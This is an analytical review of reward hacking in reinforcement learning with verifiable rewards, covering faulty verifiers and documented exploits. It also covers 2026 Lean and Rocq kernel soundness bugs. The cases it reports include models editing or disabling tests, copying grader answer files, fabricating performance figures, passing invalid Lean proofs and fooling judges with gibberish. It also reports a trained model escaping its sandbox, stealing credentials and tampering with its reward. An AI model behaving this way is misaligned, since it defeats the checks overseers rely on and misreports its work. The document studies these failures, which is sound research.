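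Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change over time, and J can still describe the direction of learning at a given moment. Accuracy may rise at first, because correct answers and exploits both replace ordinary mistakes. Gupta and Joshi think the field's largest gap is the lack of an equivalent theory for exploitable errors.

### A test with an exact measure of the truth

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares random errors in a verifier with holes in it, using a task where a computer can calculate the true score of every output. The models explain why a program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a good explanation cites the features that determined the decision and no others. The researchers trained models on faulty verifiers for 150 steps and also scored every rollout with the exact verifier.

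One of the faulty verifiers checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. It didn't penalise unnecessary features, so an explanation that cited nearly every feature scored well, and the policy learned to produce such explanations. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features when three would have been enough. On new cases the verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact verifier had raised the true score to between 0.838 and 0.905.

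Each added citation could raise the reward a little, so the policy could learn the exploit gradually. In both of the original runs with this verifier, the number of citations rose above the number in every other run within the first third of training. The explanations were not unusually long, so a developer who watched for long outputs would have missed the exploit.

Random errors also lowered the true score when they were frequent enough. The researchers flipped each feature between "cited" and "not cited" with a fixed probability before the verifier scored the explanation. At 5% the true score still rose to 0.821. At 15% it fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, and at 30% it fell to 0.641, about as low as with the hole. Rad and colleagues' rule does not strictly apply, because this noise altered the features the verifier read, not its final decision. Even so, the results are hard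 to reconcile with the idea that random errors only slow training.

The clearest difference was in the verifier's score, which is what the developers would have seen. With 15% noise, it ended well below the true score, so the run looked worse than it was. With the hole, it rose to nearly perfect while the explanations got worse.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also tries to predict the damage from an audit of the verifier. The audit measures how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations and whether it scores too high or too low on average. After adjusting for steps at which all rollouts scored the same and nothing was learned, the study found that verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage per ranking error as those that scored too low. Without this adjustment, the difference was much smaller. A verifier that ignored unnecessary citations in a slightly different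 way had about the same ranking error as the one with 15% noise, and training against either led to similar true scores.

Verifiers that gave wrong scores but still ranked rollouts mostly correctly did no clear harm, because GRPO only compares rollouts within a group. One of these verifiers used an outdated copy of the program with a rule missing. The models trained with it ended with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as those trained with the exact verifier.

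The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several settings. The sufficiency check again lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. The drop was smaller than before, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

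One of these tests did show an effect of ability. A Phi model that began with a true score of 0.672 lost only 0.017, which is indistinguishable from no loss. After more fine-tuning raised its starting score to 0.764, the model learned to exploit the flaw in the same verifier and lost 0.087.

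## Which holes trained models have exploited

In many experiments so far, researchers planted the holes or taught the policy the exploits beforehand. Trained models have also exploited unintended holes, in verifiers ranging from language-model judges to the software around Lean's kernel. For the fuzzer argument, the most useful fact about each case is how often the policy produced the exploit before training rewarded it, but few published accounts include that number.

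### Language-model judges

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tasks for AI assistants in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier checks every action that changed something on the phone against a reference solution. Some details have to match exactly, such as which email the assistant answered. A language model judges whether the assistant's free text is equivalent to the reference.

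Some tasks only ask a question, so the only action to check is the agent's final message, and the result depends almost entirely on the judge. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of this verifier, the agent learned to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent said it was giving the most common contact, but wrote a long series of nested if-statements in place of the name. The judge accepted the message even though it contained no answer.

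Froger and colleagues noticed the exploit while running these experiments, but they do not report how often the agent wrote such messages at the start. They added a general check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit in later runs. They also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 attempts by various models and found that 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. This average applies only to ordinary attempts, not to those selected by training.

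In a second case, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer, and a small language model then judged the answers that the program rejected. One run used this judge as released, and another used a copy that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job. On a test set, fine-tuning raised the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that it recognised from 49% to 62%.

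After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned judge surged. The researchers had GPT-4o mark the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint, and those marks did not rise with the reward. Most of the exploits were a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Accuracy on other problems fell, and the run eventually collapsed. The run with the unmodified judge had no such trouble.

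These answers were probably rare at first. When Lyu and colleagues later sampled a smaller Qwen model, about 1 response in 9,200 matched any of their 14 patterns for worthless answers. If the larger model was similar, this is one of the initially rarer exploits known to have taken over a training run without seeding.

An audit of the two judges would not have made clear which one a policy was more likely to exploit during training. Huang and colleagues later tested both with prepared exploits. Gibberish fooled the unmodified judge 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one 10.6%, while empty symbols such as "{" fooled them 23.6% and 29.5% of the time. The unmodified judge was therefore about as vulnerable overall, but the policy trained against it did not exploit its weaknesses before that run ended.

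### Answer checks

The rule-based programs rarely accept a wrong answer, and trained models have exploited them much less. When Huang and colleagues trained with rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks. Ray's experiments showed that such programs can have holes too, but a comparison with a short known answer gives a policy little to exploit.

A model has more room to exploit a verifier when the task asks for more than the verifier checks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles that describe a set of trains, label each one eastbound or westbound, and ask for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual verifier applies the proposed rule to the trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can pass this check by listing the answers ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound",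 and so on) instead of finding a rule. GPT-5 once disguised such a list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through a long series of individual cars.

Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming the trains and cars and rechecking the same answers, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. The models produced 40 lists across the benchmark's ten easiest levels and 458 across the ten hardest. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

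The comparison between finished models doesn't establish the cause, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides RLVR. The researchers trained two copies of one base model with the Olmo 3 recipe, changing only the verifier. With the usual verifier, a gap opened partway through training between the reward and the result of the renaming test, and it kept growing. With the renaming test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. So the exploit was nearly absent at first, and training against the weaker verifier made it common. The evidence covers only this kind of puzzle.

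### Test suites and the files around them

A coding agent usually has a command line and a folder of files, and some of those files may help decide its reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training such agents, lists the exploits its developers met before they added defences:

| What the agent did | Incidence before defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one entry while the agent works |
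| Edited the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| Downloaded the reference solution | 1.9% | Block network access |

None of this takes much searching. Reading version histories is a normal programming habit, and it becomes an exploit when the history contains the fix. The developers also found that in 2.5% of cases, through no action of the agents, the grading program applied the reference solution itself, so the reward no longer depended on the agent's work.

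*Countdown-Code* shows how such behaviour can enter before reinforcement learning starts. The model must combine several numbers into an expression that equals a target. One file holds the puzzle and another holds the test, and the model can rewrite both. A separate exact check, which does not affect the reward, records whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

The researchers first trained eight released models directly with RLVR. Six got better at the puzzles and did not learn to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat without seeing any examples of it.

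OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote about 16,000 solutions for the models to learn from. When it could not solve a puzzle, it occasionally cheated, for instance by making the test always report success. The researchers followed common practice and kept only the solutions that passed the test, which removed failures but kept successful cheating. About 190 of the 15,599 remaining solutions (about 1.2%) were exploits.

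After fine-tuning on these solutions, the six models that had previously resisted still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning quickly raised the cheating rate in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero despite fine-tuning on the same examples. A low cheating rate before reinforcement learning was therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterward.

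In small models, the share of exploits in the fine-tuning data affected either how often the model cheated or how soon it started cheating heavily. In further experiments, the researchers kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples were exploits, and at roughly 50% with the two larger shares. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with all three shares, but got there sooner when the share was larger.

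The examples also determined which hole the model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had done. On about 60% of puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B, trained without examples, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. This exploit was easy to find because the target was in a file that the task required the model to edit.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models from four companies for similar behaviour. The multi-step tasks can be solved honestly but also offer shortcuts. In one, the model has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 looked through the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them with two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and saw that it never opened the trained model the task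 asked for. R1-Zero submitted an empty file and made up the performance figures.

The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of the tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a gap in all four families of tasks. Thaman calls the comparison observational because all their training after that initial stage differs, not only the use of reinforcement learning. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, so the 0.6% amounts to very few exploits, but a twentyfold gap is still hard to explain by chance.

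The benchmark could detect these exploits because it logs every command and file access and recomputes the answers outside the model's reach. Simple changes, such as restricting access, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without lowering the success rate.

The largest model in the record is an Opus-class model that Anthropic trained in 2026 to study the effects of reward hacking. Anthropic trained it on 80 production environments that the company knew to be exploitable, and considers this a plausible picture of a training run without its usual efforts to prevent and detect exploits. The model learned to exploit the environments, and its misbehaviour extended beyond them. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training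 never carried out such attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

Because Anthropic chose environments with known holes, the experiment cannot show how often production environments have them, or how rare an exploit a large training run will find. It does suggest that earning reward from many easy exploits makes a model more likely to attack a checker it has never seen. The model may then find some exploits that it could not have found at the start.

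### The outer layers of proof checking

Two large models trained on Lean proofs got invalid proofs past the proof assistant's checks, although a proof assistant should be much harder to exploit. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 560 billion parameters. Their verifier checked that a submitted file compiled and that the theorem in it was the one assigned. The model could change everything else in the file, including the definitions and commands around the theorem. Legitimate proofs often need helper definitions, so this freedom is useful, but changing something the theorem depends on can make it trivial even if its own text stays the same.

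Around step 80, the share of accepted proofs shot up. The developers investigated and found that the model had learned several ways of cheating through the surrounding code. They wrote a stricter check that parses the whole file, went back to step 80, and resumed training with the repaired reward. They then had both versions of the model attempt 1,024 training problems:

| Requirement | Exploiting model, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
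|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The surrounding code also contains no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Of the exploiting model's proofs that passed the old checks, 71% failed the new one. The repaired run produced more valid proofs, but 29% of its proofs that passed the old checks still failed the new one, 16 steps after those exploits had stopped earning reward. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives no frequency for the exploits before the surge.

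The better-known case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released on 30 April 2025. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) reported that the model had solved 49 of 658 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition. This was far more than any earlier model had solved, and members of the Lean forum began to discuss it in a thread opened by Jiang (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2*.

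The next day, a forum member named Wang Jingting pointed out two odd proofs in the paper's appendix. Both used `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a result that would finish the current step. If the search fails, the command fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. The rest of each proof seemed to establish nothing of substance.

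Another member, Auguste Poiroux, rechecked all of DeepSeek's published proofs for miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, and at first found nothing wrong. His check used the same version of Lean as DeepSeek's and also failed to report the missing step. Others then found an incomplete proof in that collection, and a checking server built for another model, Kimina-Prover, rejected one of the proofs from the appendix. A text search later showed that `apply?` occurred in only one of the published miniF2F files.

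Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explained what had happened:

1. The model wrote a proof with `apply?` at a step it could not prove, and Lean inserted the placeholder.
2. The same proof contained a jump between type levels, which Lean uses to keep large collections of objects apart from smaller ones.
3. The combination triggered a bug in Lean's front end. Lean did not report the placeholder, did not add the theorem to its list of proved results, and never sent the proof to the kernel.
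4. DeepSeek's checking program found no complaint and counted the proof as correct.

At least three proofs passed this way: one for miniF2F, and two for PutnamBench by the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) confirmed the account a year later. The axiom check that Rute recommended would have revealed the problem, since Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist.

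Forum members were puzzled that the model had not used the trick more. "You could solve everything with it", Rute wrote. Leni Aniva suggested that training had not gone on long enough for the trick to take over. Rute's later explanation gives another reason, since `apply?` worked only when combined with a jump between type levels. In the PutnamBench proofs, the jump came from `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary number and is unusual in competition solutions.

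It is less certain that reinforcement learning taught the model this exploit. In each training iteration, Ren and colleagues sampled 8,192 proofs, 32 for each of 256 problems, and rewarded every proof that passed. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would turn up in slightly more than half of the iterations. But the evaluation drew up to 8,192 attempts per problem on miniF2F, so a few invalid proofs could have appeared by chance, without any reinforcement. According to Rute, DeepSeek's paper mentioned that the combination was common in the 7-billion-parameter model. That suggests that reinforcement taught the exploit, though the model could also have learned it from its fine-tuning data, which included earlier proofs that had passed the checks.

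Ammanamanchi and colleagues overgeneralize from the episode when they conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their evidence is three proofs that used one loophole, and EleutherAI's models mostly failed to learn exploits that their prompts hinted at.

### Rare holes and the kernel

Most of these exploits were easy to reach. Coding agents were already reading version histories and editing tests in several percent of cases. The models in *Countdown-Code* had write access to the test, and the shortcuts in Thaman's benchmark were in files that an agent would open while looking around. The single-character answers were rarer, at perhaps 1 in 10,000, and the lists of trains were close to absent at first. No published case has a measured starting rate of one in a million or below.

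The DeepSeek exploit is the best candidate for a rare hole. The bug was obscure to people, and Rute did not know whether anyone had noticed it before. But the exploit combined one ordinary command with one unusual function, and a model trained on Lean code will sometimes write both. People's surprise at an exploit is therefore poor evidence of how likely a policy is to write it. The case shows that training, like a fuzzer, can find a bug that experts have missed in widely used software, but not that it can reach an exploit the policy almost never writes.

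There appears to be no public report of a training run that found a bug in a proof assistant's kernel unaided. The documented cases involve a bug in Lean's front end, cheating through the code around a theorem, and Kimina-Prover's use of a command that brings in the compiler. People and models have found kernel bugs when they set out to look for them, but that is a different kind of search. Rute first used a more serious term for the DeepSeek case, "soundness bug", but withdrew it after Patrick Massot, another forum member, objected that it refers to faults in the kernel.

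This absence is modest evidence for Rute's side of the dispute. A policy that already earns full reward through an outer layer gains nothing from a kernel bug, and both of the large Lean runs above had an easier hole available. A run tests the kernel only if developers have first closed the holes in the outer layers, and the checks that do this have become common only since the DeepSeek episode.

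The choice of training problems can also hide a kernel exploit or make it less useful. False theorems can't be validly proved, so they push the model hardest toward exploiting the checker, and an accepted proof of one is the clearest sign that the checker has failed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants, and confirmed 398 defects, some of them theorems with a counterexample. But Ren and colleagues trained only on problems that their fine-tuned model could already solve sometimes. This filter removes false theorems unless the model already has an exploit that works on them, in which case it keeps them as solvable.

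### What goes unreported

The exploits above were found in only a few ways. A surge in reward revealed them in the runs of Huang and colleagues and of *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. Helff and colleagues, Thaman, and *Countdown-Code* had built a second, stricter check into their experiments. Outsiders found DeepSeek's by reading the published proofs. All of these methods would miss an exploit that spreads slowly in a private run with a single verifier.

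Rare exploits are especially likely to stay hidden. If each batch has 8,192 proofs and about half pass, chance alone moves the pass rate by around half a percentage point between batches, and by more if some batches contain harder problems. An exploit in one proof out of a thousand raises the pass rate by at most a tenth of a point. People who look for exploits in the reward curve therefore notice them only once they are common, which partly explains why few rare exploits are on record.

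Other omissions make exploits look more frequent than they are. Researchers seldom write a paper about reward hacking when nothing went wrong in a run. The six models that did not cheat in the first round of *Countdown-Code*, and the two runs by Huang and colleagues in which the reward stayed accurate, were reported because they served as comparisons for models that did cheat. Researchers also choose their settings with exploits in mind. Anthropic selected environments it knew to be exploitable, and Thaman designed tasks with shortcuts. Nobody has published a count of all RLVR runs, so the share that ended in an exploit can't be calculated.

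A training run can contain exploits even if nobody notices any. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. The run made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. If someone had confirmed that every accepted program was a real solution, the 3/n rule would put the exploit rate below about 1 in 67,000 for the policies that the run sampled. The paper cautions that the reward curve measures how well the model optimised the verification pipeline, which is not necessarily progress on the original tasks.

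## How many holes deliberate search finds in proof kernels

People and models that set out to break a kernel have tested premise 1 more directly than the two large Lean runs did. They succeeded several times in 2026, against both Lean and Rocq, an older proof assistant called Coq until 2025.

### What a kernel has to check

People using a proof assistant rarely write out every step of a proof. In Lean, they give short commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n". A part of the front end called the *elaborator* expands these commands into a *proof term*, a complete proof in a small formal language, and the kernel checks each step. The elaborator can find the term by any method, including guesses from a language model, because the kernel should reject any wrong step.

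According to the Ethereum Foundation, a bug in the elaborator cannot prove anything false, but it can lead the kernel to verify a valid proof of a statement the user didn't intend. The DeepSeek exploit is consistent with this, since the kernel never received the theorem.

Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns the pair in reverse order. The kernel checks the proof by confirming that the function returns what its type specifies, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't pass text where a number belongs. In Isabelle, a third proof assistant, a theorem is instead a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, one inference at a time.

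In Lean and Rocq, the statement *False* is a type with no values, so it should have no proof. A function on a type has to cover each way of building a value of that type. False has none, so a user can define a function from it to any statement without covering any cases. Given a proof of False, such a function returns a proof of the chosen statement, which could be 0 = 1, the Riemann hypothesis, or that hypothesis's negation.

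A single proof of False is therefore the most general exploit a theorem-proving model could find, because it can be used to prove any statement, including false ones, which have no honest proof. The model would only have to start every answer with it.

Kernels are small compared with the systems around them, but they do more than apply rules of logic. They check whether two expressions compute to the same value, and they sort types into levels, called *universes*, because a type that could contain itself would lead to a paradox. When a user defines a new kind of data, such as lists or trees, the kernels of Lean and Rocq check the definition. Lean's kernel also generates a *recursor*, the rule for reasoning and computing over the new type. Isabelle leaves most of this work to code outside its kernel, which builds new data types from simpler definitions, so a mistake in that code can't create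 a false theorem.

Most of the 2026 bugs were in the code for these additional tasks. Thomas, who bet on Lean's community in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, singles out the definitions of new types as a weak spot. He would also like Lean to have a written mathematical specification, because its type theory is currently, in effect, whatever the kernel accepts. Without one, reviewers can only check the code against what the developers intended.

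### How often people have found holes

Rocq, formerly Coq, has kept the longest public record. Its *critical-bugs.md* covers critical bugs since version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20 lists 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one fixed bug that probably could not have been exploited. Version 8.0 came out in 2004 and version 8.20 in 2024, so the list grew by nearly three bugs a year. About a dozen entries concern problems outside the kernel, such as the command that reports a proof's assumptions, a separate checking program, or library axioms that contradict one another. Without those, the rate is still about two a year.

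Nineteen of the fixed bugs were in the code that decides whether two expressions have the same value, much of it written for speed. One bug confused the constructors of types that had more than 256 of them. Another translated names in a way that made True and False identical.

Some holes stayed open for years, including two that a single change introduced on 23 May 2006. Rocq's developers fixed one in October 2011 and the other in January 2014. Rute's case for a small kernel relied partly on the many experts who have inspected the code. Rocq's record suggests that expert inspection finds holes but can take more than seven years.

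For many of the bugs, the list also gives a rough estimate of how likely someone writing ordinary proofs is to run into them. The developers considered one bug unlikely to come up by chance, and another required plugin code that probably only an attacker would write. But Enrico Tassi found one by running Rocq's separate checker on the Mathematical Components library, a large collection of honest proofs, and according to the list, users could exploit that bug by mistake. So people writing ordinary proofs can run into some of a kernel's holes, even if they are unlikely to run into most of them.

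New code also brings new holes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026) describes one that lasted from version 8.20 until version 9.2.0. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if its calls work on ever smaller pieces of the input, because a function that never finishes can lead to a contradiction. One part of this check examined a function's calls to itself but ignored calls between functions defined together. The kernel could therefore accept a definition as terminating even if an argument grew as it passed from one function to another. This made it possible to construct a number equal to its own successor, and from that to prove False. The proof needed no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and Rocq's report on its assumptions listed none.

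A second hole was still open in Rocq 9.2.0. Rocq lets a user switch off the universe check inside one module, and should turn it back on when the module ends. According to OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, the kernel kept a second copy of the setting and didn't restore it. Rocq reported that the check was on, but the kernel still accepted terms that the check should have rejected.

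Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Its creator, Lawrence Paulson, acknowledged them in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written after Lean's trouble in July 2026. He added that for all he knew, "a new and monstrous bug" would turn up the next day. His remarks don't include a rate to compare with Rocq's.

Lean's release notes list eight confirmed soundness bugs and one possible one between 22 July and 14 September 2026, about as many in eight weeks as Rocq's list gained in three years. The discovery rate depends on how hard people look as well as on how many holes there are, and the people looking at Lean that summer had new models to help them, so the higher rate doesn't show that Lean's kernel is worse.

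### Three days with Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, Stérin ran the most systematic comparison. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False in Rocq, Lean's official kernel and unofficial Lean checkers. The search lasted about 72 hours, and experts supplied tips.

The model produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, three across two of the unofficial Lean checkers, and none in Lean's official kernel. The Rocq list gains seven bugs about every two and a half years on average, but the seven Rocq proofs may represent fewer than seven bugs because two proofs can exploit the same hole.

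The discovery of seven holes in Rocq and none in Lean is weak evidence that Lean is sounder, because the tips for Rocq were more precise. A tip starts the model's search close to a fault, so fewer steps remain, much as a good seed file does in fuzzing.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory (Brossard, 2026), reports that the bug behind the Collatz episode in July was in every version of Lean 4 up to at least 4.31.0. The bug was therefore already in the kernel when Opus 4.6 searched it and found nothing, so that result was little evidence that the kernel was sound. Automated tools had similarly missed the FFmpeg flaw when it was already in the code.

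### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a developer of the verified proof checker Candle, published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, later wrote a postmortem, much of which skybrian reproduces in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar had made the proof with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour later.

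The missing check involved types that take parameters, such as "list of numbers", where "numbers" is the parameter. A *phantom* parameter is one that a type declares but never mentions in its contents. When a new type contained another type, the kernel built an auxiliary copy of the inner type from its contents and worked on the copy. The copy left out any phantom parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A user could put an ill-formed expression there and then derive False.

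Nanoda did check the spot that Lean skipped, but it had a separate fault. It did not verify the name of the record's type in *projections*, which are expressions that take one field out of a record. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault independently, and it had been fixed only a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof used the spot that Lean skipped to hold an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept. Brossard's advisory confuses the two faults and describes the projection check as missing from Lean's kernel. De Moura's account is more reliable because he wrote the fix.

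Unlike in the DeepSeek case, the front end would have caught the error here. Thomas notes that it rejects the bad definition when written as ordinary Lean source. The exploit therefore had to use a *metaprogram*, code that runs while Lean processes a file, to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

Neither of the two checks Rute recommended after the DeepSeek episode would have caught this exploit. Brossard used the bug to build a proof that 0 = 1, and Lean's axiom check listed no axioms for it. Comparing the theorem before and after would also miss the exploit, because the statement did not change. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the exploit works even with Comparator, the tool on which Max and Thomas based their wager. By contrast, the axiom check does expose a proof of False that Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*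 (2026) obtained in September from compiled code outside the kernel.

### Whether the exploit was deliberate

If a model broke the kernel while honestly trying to settle the Collatz conjecture, the episode would be close to what the fuzzer argument predicts for training. The published accounts differ on whether this happened. Brossard credits Gopinathan with discovering the bug and Kumar only with the exploit, so the discovery could have been accidental. The release notes credit Kumar with the discovery and Gopinathan with the report. Max writes in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to launch his company, which relies on Candle.

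The proof supports Max's account. It reached the kernel by a route that ordinary proofs do not take, and a single expression in it got past two checkers with unrelated faults. A proof attempt that had simply gone wrong would be unlikely to have both features. Kumar very probably published the disproof as a demonstration.

It is harder to tell how much of the work the model did. Kumar believes the nanoda repair a week earlier was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of that bug. His uncertainty suggests that the model, not Kumar, came up with at least that half of the exploit. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, proposed another explanation for the timing, that models strong enough to find this bug had just become available. Several people would then find similar bugs independently at about the same time.

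In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

### The other Lean bugs of 2026

Three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean's developers released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A proof must not contain a *free variable*, a placeholder that nothing in the proof introduces. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for a third kind of declaration, called opaque. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an exploit required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug added little to what an attacker could do.

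Comparator avoids this kind of attack by exporting a proof as plain data and checking it in a fresh process. A bug that survives the export is more serious, because no hidden code has to be running when the kernel makes its decision. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) sorts the bugs fixed by 10 August in this way:

| What the kernel or the code around it got wrong | Does an exploit also pass Comparator? |
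|---|---|
| Allowed free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin) | No |
| Skipped expressions given for phantom parameters (Kumar) | Yes |
| Failed to recognise that some universe levels could turn out to be the level of propositions | Yes |
| Let users choose names that clash with the kernel's internal ones | No |
| Had a fault in the module system | No |

The same release added several checks against problems that nobody had shown to be exploitable. One was another rule about free variables, which the notes list as a possible soundness issue.

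Three more ways to prove False followed five weeks later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attributes them to adversarial testing with AI.

The first hole was in the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that it had found equal, so if A equalled B and B equalled C, it took A to equal C without checking. That is valid for equality itself, but the kernel's equality test is incomplete and fails to recognise some equal expressions. With the grouping, the result of a comparison could depend on which comparisons had come before. A crafted input made the kernel accept a comparison at one stage and reject it at another. The kernel then generated a recursor whose type didn't match its computation rule, and this mismatch allowed a proof of False.

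Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves one such exploit in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of test cases for Lean checkers. The kernel grouped expressions in this way only if their *hashes* matched. A hash is a short number computed from an expression, and two different expressions rarely share one. Whoever built the exploit had to choose expressions whose hashes matched at one stage of the kernel's work but not at a later one. The exported file is about 5,500 lines long. Versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 of the official kernel all accepted it, while most of the independent checkers in the collection reject it. OpenAI's agent produced two different exploits from the same fault.

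The second bug was a wrong default. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so it restricts what a program can extract from a proof. Before applying the restriction, the kernel had to check whether it was handling a proof. If the check was inconclusive, the kernel defaulted to "not a proof" and skipped the restriction instead of rejecting the input. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False.

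The third was in the Lean runtime, the software that manages memory for the kernel. The runtime kept a 32-bit count of how many parts of a program were using each object, and an input that pushed the count past its maximum made it wrong. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could corrupt the kernel's data and yield a proof of False. The same release stopped accepting older versions of GMP, an external library for arithmetic with large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean unsound in rare cases. Lean's trusted computing base therefore included the runtime and GMP as well as the small inspected core in Rute's argument.

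Premise 1 was thus true of Lean's kernel for at least part of 2026, and of Rocq's, which settles the question for the official kernels that training runs had available up to September. Rute had doubted that a carefully built checker would always have bugs, and the next version of a kernel could still have none. Some recent checkers come with a formal proof that they never accept a wrong proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community ran two such checkers on the Riemann hypothesis proof in November.

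### From attacking a kernel to training against one

Most of Rute's argument still holds if a training run can't reach the holes. The people and models that found these bugs had several advantages over a policy in training, the largest being that they were looking for bugs. Stérin asked for a proof of False, while a policy in an ordinary run is asked to prove a given theorem. EleutherAI's experiments showed that models in that situation can leave a known exploit almost unused.

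Deliberate searchers can also read the kernel's source code, write a small test for a function they suspect, and use the way it fails to narrow the search. A policy that receives one bit of reward per attempt learns nothing from an exploit that nearly works. It also has to fit the whole exploit into one rollout, whereas Opus 4.6 had three days.

Hash collisions show how large the difference can be. Both Brossard's demonstration and the exploit in the Arena needed one. If a hash has 32 bits, two expressions chosen without regard to their hashes collide with a probability of about 1 in 4.3 billion. There are no near misses, as in the version of the four-byte program that compares all four characters at once, so a policy that doesn't know it needs a collision would have to be extraordinarily lucky to find one. An agent that does know can write a program that computes the hashes of 77,000 different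 expressions. This takes a computer well under a second and has an even chance of finding at least one colliding pair.

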